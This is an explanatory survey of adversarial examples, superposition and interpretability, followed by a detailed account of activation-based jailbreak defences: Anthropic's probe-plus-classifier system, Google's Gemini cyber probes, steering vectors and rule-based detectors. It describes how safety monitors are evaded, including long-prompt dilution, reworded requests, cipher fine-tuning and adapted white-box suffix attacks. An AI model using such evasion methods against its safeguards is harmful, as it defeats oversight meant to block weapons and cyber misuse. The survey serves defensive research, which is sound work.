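*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in image classification and related tasks. In some studies, the heatmaps had no effect on accuracy, while in others they helped or harmed performance depending on the image. Heatmaps can also lead people to accept a wrong answer uncritically.

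*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) tested people on both ordinary and attacked images. Participants saw a picture with the network's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the similar images helped most. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the network working alone. On attacked pictures of dogs, participants did best when they saw the confidence score without a heatmap or similar images. But an attacker can often make a network confident in a wrong label, so this result may not hold for other attacks.

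Attackers can also use heatmaps, as in the saliency-map attack mentioned earlier. An attacker who can only query a model normally has to estimate its gradient, but a service that returns a gradient heatmap with every answer reveals much of that gradient. Developers can reduce this risk by showing heatmaps only to their own analysts, but then the people affected by a decision would have no explanation of it.

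## Does making a model robust make it easier to interpret?

Adversarially trained image classifiers are easier to interpret in at least one way. Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier, drawn as a heatmap, tends to follow shapes a person would recognise, while an ordinary classifier's gradient usually looks like noise. It is less clear whether adversarial training also makes a network's internal features easier to interpret.

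The linear classifier from earlier sections shows how adversarial training can change the gradient. Its gradient is its list of weights. Before adversarial training, these all have the same size, so the heatmap is an even speckle. If the 300 weights that remain after training belong to pixels on a dog's head and legs, the heatmap shows a dog.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are predictive but fragile. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is

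- useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- robustly useful if the average is still above zero when an attacker makes y × f(x + δ) as low as the budget allows.

The 10,000 faint features in the earlier example are useful but not robust, because a small shift makes each of them point to the wrong label on average.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image faintly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images. It correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations were almost the only thing in the training images that matched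 the new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of those classes.

In a harsher version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would get nearly every test image wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

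This account also explains how adversarial training changes a model's gradients. Suppose that two measurements average 1 and 0.2 in one class and −1 and −0.2 in the other, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. Its gradient points almost entirely along the second measurement, 76 degrees from the line that joins the two class averages. Ilyas and colleagues prove that in such a setting, adversarial training acts roughly as if every measurement were noisier. Adding 0.25 to both variances changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.77 and reduces the angle to 33 degrees. Moving an input along the new gradient makes it look much more like a member of the other class, which may be why people can recognise what the gradient shows.

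By the same argument, no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on patterns they cannot see. A method that smooths a heatmap until it looks sensible hides part of what the model used. On this view, developers who want readable explanations have to change how they train the model.

### Where this account falls short

Some attacks exploit quirks of a single network rather than patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of an ordinary network from different random starting weights, and measured how far each successful attack on the original moved the copies' outputs. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the attacks moved those outputs less than a tenth as far as swapping in a real image of the other class would. The researchers also built a relabelled training set from attacks designed to affect only one network.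 A network trained on it was 11.3% accurate, barely better than guessing.

At the usual budget of 8/255, however, only 0.2% of the attacks were of this kind, so Ilyas and colleagues' account covers nearly all the attacks at that budget. Adversarial training also had the effect expected from their account. The smallest change that altered the patterns shared by all the copies averaged about 3/255 for ordinary networks and 13/255 for adversarially trained ones.

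A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They tried to build a dataset with only robust features by adjusting the pixels of unrelated pictures until an adversarially trained network gave each one almost the same late-layer activations as a chosen training image. An ordinary network trained on these images became partly robust without training on attacks. In the repeat by Crawford and colleagues, its robust accuracy at 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. But at 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

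According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the outputs of the copies. They conclude that the network had again learned fragile patterns, from images that were supposed to contain none. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests how this could happen. A fragile feature may respond to a small part of a visible one, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, in which case no filter can remove the fragile feature and keep the visible one.

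### Superposition

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, while a newer hypothesis attributes it to how networks store what they learn. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, and that later layers compute the feature's strength by taking a dot product with that direction. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. The image classifier ResNet-18 uses 512 activations to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, so some of the directions must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

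The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each pair is −0.5. If an image contains only feature 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features, as long as they seldom occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so those two features appear half as strong as they are.

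Now suppose an image contains none of the features, and an attacker pushes the activations 0.6 in the direction opposite feature 1, to (−0.6, 0). The readings become −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the network registers features 2 and 3. If the three features were at right angles to each other in three dimensions, the same push would give readings of −0.6, 0 and 0, and the network would register nothing.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022. In a large network the overlaps are small but numerous. Suppose one feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Activating one of the others by 0.1 raises the first feature's reading by only 0.01, but activating all 50 raises it by 0.5. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the network can cancel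 the interference by subtracting a small constant, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that no ordinary image produces.

If this is the main weakness behind adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Each neuron could then represent a single feature, which would make the network easier to interpret.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows in advance which features a real network has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover them by rewriting activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the following form:

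z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

- x is the list of activations from one layer, and x′ is the reconstruction.
- d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary's directions, which also form the rows of W.
- z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths of the corresponding features.
- b is a list of constants, and λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features.

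For the plane, the right dictionary contains the three feature directions. With b set to zero, the autoencoder returns strengths of 1, 0 and 0 for the activations (1, 0) and reconstructs them exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43). The missing half is reconstruction error, which a researcher who looks only at the strengths will not see.

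The error also contains features that are too rare or weak for the dictionary to include, and anything that the network does not store as a direction, such as the circles in which some networks arrange concepts of time. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured how much this error matters in a CLIP image encoder by replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. On images that the model had originally classified correctly, accuracy was 99% after replacing layer 2, 5 or 8, but 86% after replacing layer 11, so some decisions depended on what the autoencoder had left out. On attacked images, replacing layer 11 raised accuracy from zero to only 11%, so most of the attacks still worked.

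The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues found that when λ was small, enlarging the dictionary kept producing more features, because the autoencoder split single features into pieces.

### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A network overlaps its features more when few of them are present at once, so they controlled this overlap, called superposition, by varying the share of features present in the data from 100% down to 10% across 30 networks. They attacked each network with a single gradient step a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

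They then adversarially trained networks on the same range of data, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one matched pair, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation.

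Another possibility is that adversarial training confines a network's activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before. For example, a network that stores 200 features in 100 dimensions has as much superposition as one that stores 1,000 in 500.

PGD attacks increased the number of active autoencoder features in the last layer from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so the increase may only mean that they represent unfamiliar activations badly.

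Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism directly. Their toy networks receive evidence for several classes, pass it through a narrow layer and output the class with the most evidence. Because a simple sum gives the right answer, the researchers could recompute it after each attack and discard any attack that had changed it. They derived the best perturbation from the angles between the class directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

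This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the derived perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD follows whether or not the features overlap. Varying the overlap gives better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In a two-dimensional layer, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four and 11.1% with eight.

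The toy networks may also explain why attacks transfer. Attacks on one network worked on another 98% of the time when the training data forced both to arrange their features in the same way, but only 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

The experiments on real images used vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The table shows the average overlap between class directions (measured by absolute cosine similarity) and how well that overlap predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. The perturbation budget is 2/255.

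| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation with side effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap clearly shapes the attacks, but reducing it by four-fifths hardly raised robust accuracy. Among the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the nearly constant robust accuracy that the vulnerability does not come from a lack of capacity. The same result suggests that overlap in the final layer does not make these networks fragile, although the earlier layers may still contain plenty of it. They claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial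 examples.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues set out to measure superposition in real networks, and their results contradict the simplest version of the hypothesis. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation and turn the shares into an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If four features each have 25% of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so in a layer of two neurons it is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second. On toy networks with known features, the measure correlated with the correct values at 0.94.

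They then adversarially trained networks of many sizes with PGD. The effect on F depended on how hard the task was for the network, whereas F should have fallen every time if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. When networks distinguished only two classes of small greyscale images, F rose, at most doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the later ones.

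This seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results, but the two teams used different data. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same network has far less spare capacity on ImageNet, where Bereska and colleagues' rule would predict a reduction. Calculating F for the ImageNet networks would test this.

The two measures also capture different things. F can rise from 2.6 to 4 when the same four features share the activation more evenly, even if the angles between them stay the same. A robust network could therefore have a higher F and less harmful interference. Similarly, Gorton and Lewis noticed that their robust toy networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict. They suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. The results of Bereska and colleagues show that adversarial training doesn't always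 reduce superposition, but they don't rule out a causal role for interference.

### What a causal link would mean for defence

If interference causes much of the vulnerability, developers could look for weak points by measuring how much a network's features overlap, without guessing which attack to run. A training method that separated those features would then make the network both more robust and easier to interpret.

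Reducing superposition might also make a network less capable, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one. A layer of 512 neurons that stores two features per dimension holds 1,024 features. Without overlap, it would hold only 512 unless the developer doubled its width, and doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights. This would be another reason why robust models lose clean accuracy. The large networks that gained features in the experiments of Bereska and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to avoid this loss by making the network larger.

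The link might also not be causal. Adversarial training could remove fragile patterns from what a network learns, and this alone could make the network more robust, make its gradients more recognisable and leave it with fewer features to store. In that case, separating the features of an ordinary network would make it easier to interpret without making it harder to attack.

To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to change the amount of interference in a real network directly. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this, but Bereska and colleagues suggest changing the network's design to limit superposition. Researchers could train several networks of the same size on the same unattacked images and vary only how much their features overlap. They would then measure robust accuracy, including under attacks that do not use gradients, in case the new design masks the gradients.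 If robust accuracy rose steadily as overlap fell, interference would be a cause, and the size of the rise would show how important it is. They would also have to check that all the networks still used the same fragile patterns, because a network that had dropped them would be more robust for the reason Ilyas and colleagues give.

Even this experiment would not show whether people understand robust networks better than ordinary ones. None of the three papers on superposition tested this, and reconstruction error and feature counts are only indirect evidence of it. A more direct test would be to give people descriptions of a network's features, ask them to predict how the network will classify new images, and compare their accuracy on robust and ordinary networks.

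## How are internal activations used to stop attacks?

Developers can read a model's activations to detect a harmful request, or change them to make the model less likely to comply. Anthropic and Google have built detectors that read activations in their commercial models. These detectors stop many known attacks and add very little to the cost of running a model. However, attackers who know everything about a model and its detector can often find harmful prompts that the detector misses.

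### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

- x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations at one token.
- w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that the probe learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless.
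- b is a constant, also learned.

Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and b is −2. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. Any positive score gives a probability above 50%. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

A probe can be far smaller than a separate model that checks the conversation, because the probe reuses what the language model has already computed to reply, whereas the separate model has to interpret the text from scratch.

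### Anthropic's production system

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguard against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one language model to check the prompt and another to check the reply. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses much less compute and begins with a linear probe. It also judges each reply together with the prompt, because some replies are recognisably harmful only when read with the prompt.

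The system works as follows while Claude writes a reply:

1. At each token, the probe reads the activations from every layer of the model and computes a score.
2. The software averages this score with the scores of recent tokens.
3. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The software combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
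5. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the reply.

Suppose the final score's threshold is 0 and the probe scores an exchange at 3. If the second classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, and the system blocks the reply. If the classifier gives it −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the reply continues. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only with a strong score in the opposite direction.

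Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges written by human testers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier than another text-reading classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's score stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text-reading classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. In the same test, a probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

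### Smoothing and weighting

Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is (8 − 30) ÷ 16 ≈ −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of about 20%. Without averaging, that token would give a probability above 99.9%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the probability is 88%. The live system uses a running average in which older scores gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

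The second change addresses a mismatch between the labels, which each cover a whole exchange, and the probe, which has to make a prediction at every token. Suppose two chemistry conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, because one of the two conversations is labelled "harmful".

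Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position a weight in the loss:

weight of a position = e^(average score there) ÷ sum of e^(average score) over all positions

If the average scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. In a harmful exchange, training barely penalises the probe for scoring the beginning as harmless, provided that it detects the harm when it appears. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily. This suits the system, because one flag stops the rest of the reply.

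### What it costs

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, this comes to

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, uses about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token. The probe uses about 1/21,000 as many.

In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. With the figures above, the complete system averages 377,000 + 0.055 × 8 billion, or about 440 million, operations per token, and the second classifier accounts for 99.9% of them. A probe that needed less computation would therefore save almost nothing, but a more accurate one that escalated half as many exchanges would cut the total by about half.

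### How well it held up

Anthropic paid people to attack four successive versions of the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. Each attacker looked for one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Language models graded the answers.

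| Version | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the combined score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The paper also defines the term more loosely, as a jailbreak that works on most of the questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, so it would probably count under that definition.

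The evidence that the new system is more secure is much weaker than the evidence that it costs less to run. Testers found too few high-risk vulnerabilities to establish that the final version is harder to break than the others. If it were as vulnerable as the version before it, 198,000 attempts would uncover 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the first version in the table, they would uncover one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates assume the attempts were independent, but attackers learn from their failures. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series, and the versions protected different Claude models.

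The paid attackers were not the strongest available either. They found no universal jailbreak in the preceding version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. This does not show that the probe would fail, because the preceding version used two text-reading classifiers and no probe.

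The measure also leaves out any strategy that gets five or fewer questions answered, although a real attacker might need the answer to only one. It covers only misuse involving weapons. On the other hand, a successful attack may produce worse answers than the model would normally give. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the attacks that had defeated earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

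### Why most flags may be false alarms

In a December 2025 trial, the final version flagged 0.05% of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original 2025 system had flagged 0.38%. The paper does not report how many of the flagged conversations were real attacks. As with the detector for network traffic, most flags could be false if attacks are rare.

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with such weapons. A million exchanges would include 10 attacks and produce 500 flags. Even if the system caught every attack, 490 of the flags (98%) would be false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, at least 400 of the 500 flags would still be false. For half the flags to be correct, at least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be an attack.

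False alarms at this rate inconvenience few people, because at most one harmless exchange in about 2,000 has its reply blocked. But a single flag would be poor evidence that a user is dangerous, so a company would need more evidence before suspending an account or alerting the authorities.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's system, they monitor only the user's messages, not the model's replies.

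The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a short harmful request anywhere among them. A basic linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose that a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and that harmless tokens each score −1. The request averages 10 on its own, but in an otherwise harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

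Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each short stretch of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt with 900,000 such stretches has about a 59% chance of a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes an average over every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and uses the highest average. The table compares this probe with two others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify each prompt.

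| | Basic linear probe | Probe with weighted average of whole prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Reworded attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

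The new probe design almost solved the problem of long prompts, even though the selected probe was trained only on short ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The new design helped much less against attacks in which another model had reworded each harmful request. The selected probe missed 42% of these, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

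They rank the methods by a measure that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On this measure, the best probe had an error of 2.38%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results do not support their claim that one of their probes outperformed all the language models they tested. The better argument for probes is that their error rates are close to those of the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

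As at Anthropic, a combination worked best. The software accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's decision on those prompts is final, whereas Anthropic's system blends the two scores. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini.

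The results for Claude and Gemini are not comparable, because the systems detect different kinds of harm and were tested on different attacks. A probe that reads every layer might also do better on reworded attacks than Google's, which reads only one. Kramár and colleagues say they did not test this.

### Steering a model away from harm

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A developer adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer. The hard part is finding a vector that makes the model refuse harmful requests without changing how it responds to others.

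The method that Assogba and colleagues compared with circuit breakers, called CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder to find this vector. It starts from pairs of prompts. One prompt is a plain harmful request, which the model would normally refuse, and the other contains the same request inside a jailbreak. For each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, the software looks only at the words of the request and computes

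shift = average strength in the plain request − average strength in the same words inside the jailbreak.

Suppose that a feature has an average strength of 2 in the plain request and 0.5 inside the jailbreak. The shift is 1.5, and adding 1.5 to the feature would restore its usual strength. Statistical tests select the features that shift consistently across many pairs. At run time, the software applies

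new activations = old activations + α × (shift₁d₁ + shift₂d₂ + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the selected features' directions and α sets how strong the steering is. The part in brackets never changes, so the developer can calculate it once and does not need to run the autoencoder on each prompt. But this also means that harmless prompts receive exactly the same push as harmful ones, so strong steering can make a model less useful.

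Assogba and colleagues trained CC-Delta on five kinds of jailbreak and tested it on thirteen, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On all four, it balanced safety and usefulness better than a standard method that computes a steering vector directly from the activations. The advantage held for kinds of jailbreak not in the training data, and also for PAIR, which rewrites a prompt up to 20 times in response to the model's replies. An attacker who knew how CC-Delta worked could design a more specific attack than PAIR.

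The main drawback was that as steering made the models safer, their scores on a test of following detailed instructions fell roughly in proportion. Their scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed little. A jailbreak is a set of instructions, so making a model less willing to follow jailbreaks may also affect how it follows ordinary instructions. Good results often required changing tens or hundreds of features. This may explain why earlier researchers, who changed only a handful, found that steering with autoencoders worked poorly.

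### Rules based on named features

Neither a probe's score nor a steering vector gives a reason that a person can easily check. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried to build a detector from features that people can name. The system, later renamed ConceptGuard, applies logical rules, such as "block the prompt if these eight features are all active", to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

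Researchers trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 features were active often enough to use. Of these, 339 responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases, such as the word "here" in an opening sentence that all the prompts shared. The other 134 responded to meaningful subjects, such as crime and the police.

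A feature counts as active when its strength is well above its average. The next table compares three rules with the model's own refusals and Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier. Aswal and Hudelot sampled 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts for the test.

| Block the prompt if | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any of the 134 features is active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
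| at least 8 are active on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| all 134 are active | 0% | 0% |
| the model itself refuses | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard flags it | 39.2% | 0% |

The best rule blocked twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the safe ones. Few people would use an assistant that rejected so many harmless questions, though Aswal and Hudelot describe this rate of false alarms as low. The true figures may be worse, because they seem to have chosen each rule's settings on the same prompts they used to report the results.

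The features were also hard to interpret as named concepts. All 134 were active on several categories of harm, and 131 responded to "illegal and dangerous activities". A rule based on such features can show which ones triggered it, but not precisely what was wrong with the prompt. The experiment covered only the first layer of a small model, where features tend to be simple. Later layers of a larger model might have clearer ones.

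### New kinds of input

A probe is trained on examples, so it may fail on inputs unlike them, as Google's did on long and reworded prompts. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), however, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues found that a probe worked on unfamiliar inputs. They considered an attacker who pays a company to fine-tune its model and uses the training data to teach the model a code. The attacker can then ask harmful questions in this code, which a text filter may miss.

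A linear probe on one layer detected over 99% of the coded harmful requests, including requests in codes that were not in its training data. It did better than both an ordinary language model and the fine-tuned model when each was prompted to look for harmful messages. This is probably because the model has to work out what a coded question means before it can answer, so its activations represent the harmful meaning even when the text looks harmless. The probe's false alarm rate was low to moderate, depending on the test.

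This suggests that a new input is less of a problem if the model represents it much like a familiar one. But the same paper also found at least 100 directions in the activations, all at right angles to one another, that could each separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A linear probe reads only one direction, so it could miss a request that appears harmful only along others. Using several probes might help, though the paper's warning is only that any single probe runs this risk.

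### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, re-tested four detectors that look inside a model. They assumed a white-box attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Three of the detectors read activations:

- HiddenDetect compares them with a direction associated with refusals.
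- SaP checks whether they lie inside a region that it has learned to treat as safe.
- HSF passes the activations from the last layer to a small neural network.

The fourth, GradSafe, uses gradients. The researchers set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and attacked it with a version of GCG, a suffix search, adapted to that detector. They also built their own detector, MTK.

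| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught, Llama-2 | Adapted attacks caught, Vicuna | Harmless prompts with sensitive words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 2% |

On Vicuna, the four earlier detectors caught none of the adapted attacks. Carlini and Wagner found the same for image detectors in 2017, as did Nasr and colleagues for separate detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections.

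The last column concerns harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to bake a cake in the shape of a bomb. Adding such questions to the earlier detectors' training data usually reduced false alarms, but also made the detectors miss more attacks. For instance, SaP's false alarms fell from 3% to 1%, while the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%.

MTK compares a prompt with a fixed set of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer of the model. At each layer, it ranks the set by how close each prompt's activations are to those of the new prompt, and records how high the closest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt usually has harmless neighbours at every layer. A jailbreak tends to start near the harmful prompts and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, where the model is preparing to comply. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags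 any unusual sequence of ranks.

MTK did far better than the others against the adapted attacks, but it was not secure. On Llama-2, 72% of the attacks made the model comply and MTK missed 24%, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 17% made the model comply and got past MTK. Their estimate for Vicuna is 13%. An attacker who can make several attempts would probably succeed.

These figures may also be too favourable, because MTK's designers also designed the attack on it. Positions in a sorted list change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and the attack had to rely on an approximation. A detector can resist such an attack without being robust, as with the image defences that masked their gradients. A fairer test would include attacks that do not need gradients, run by researchers with no stake in the result.

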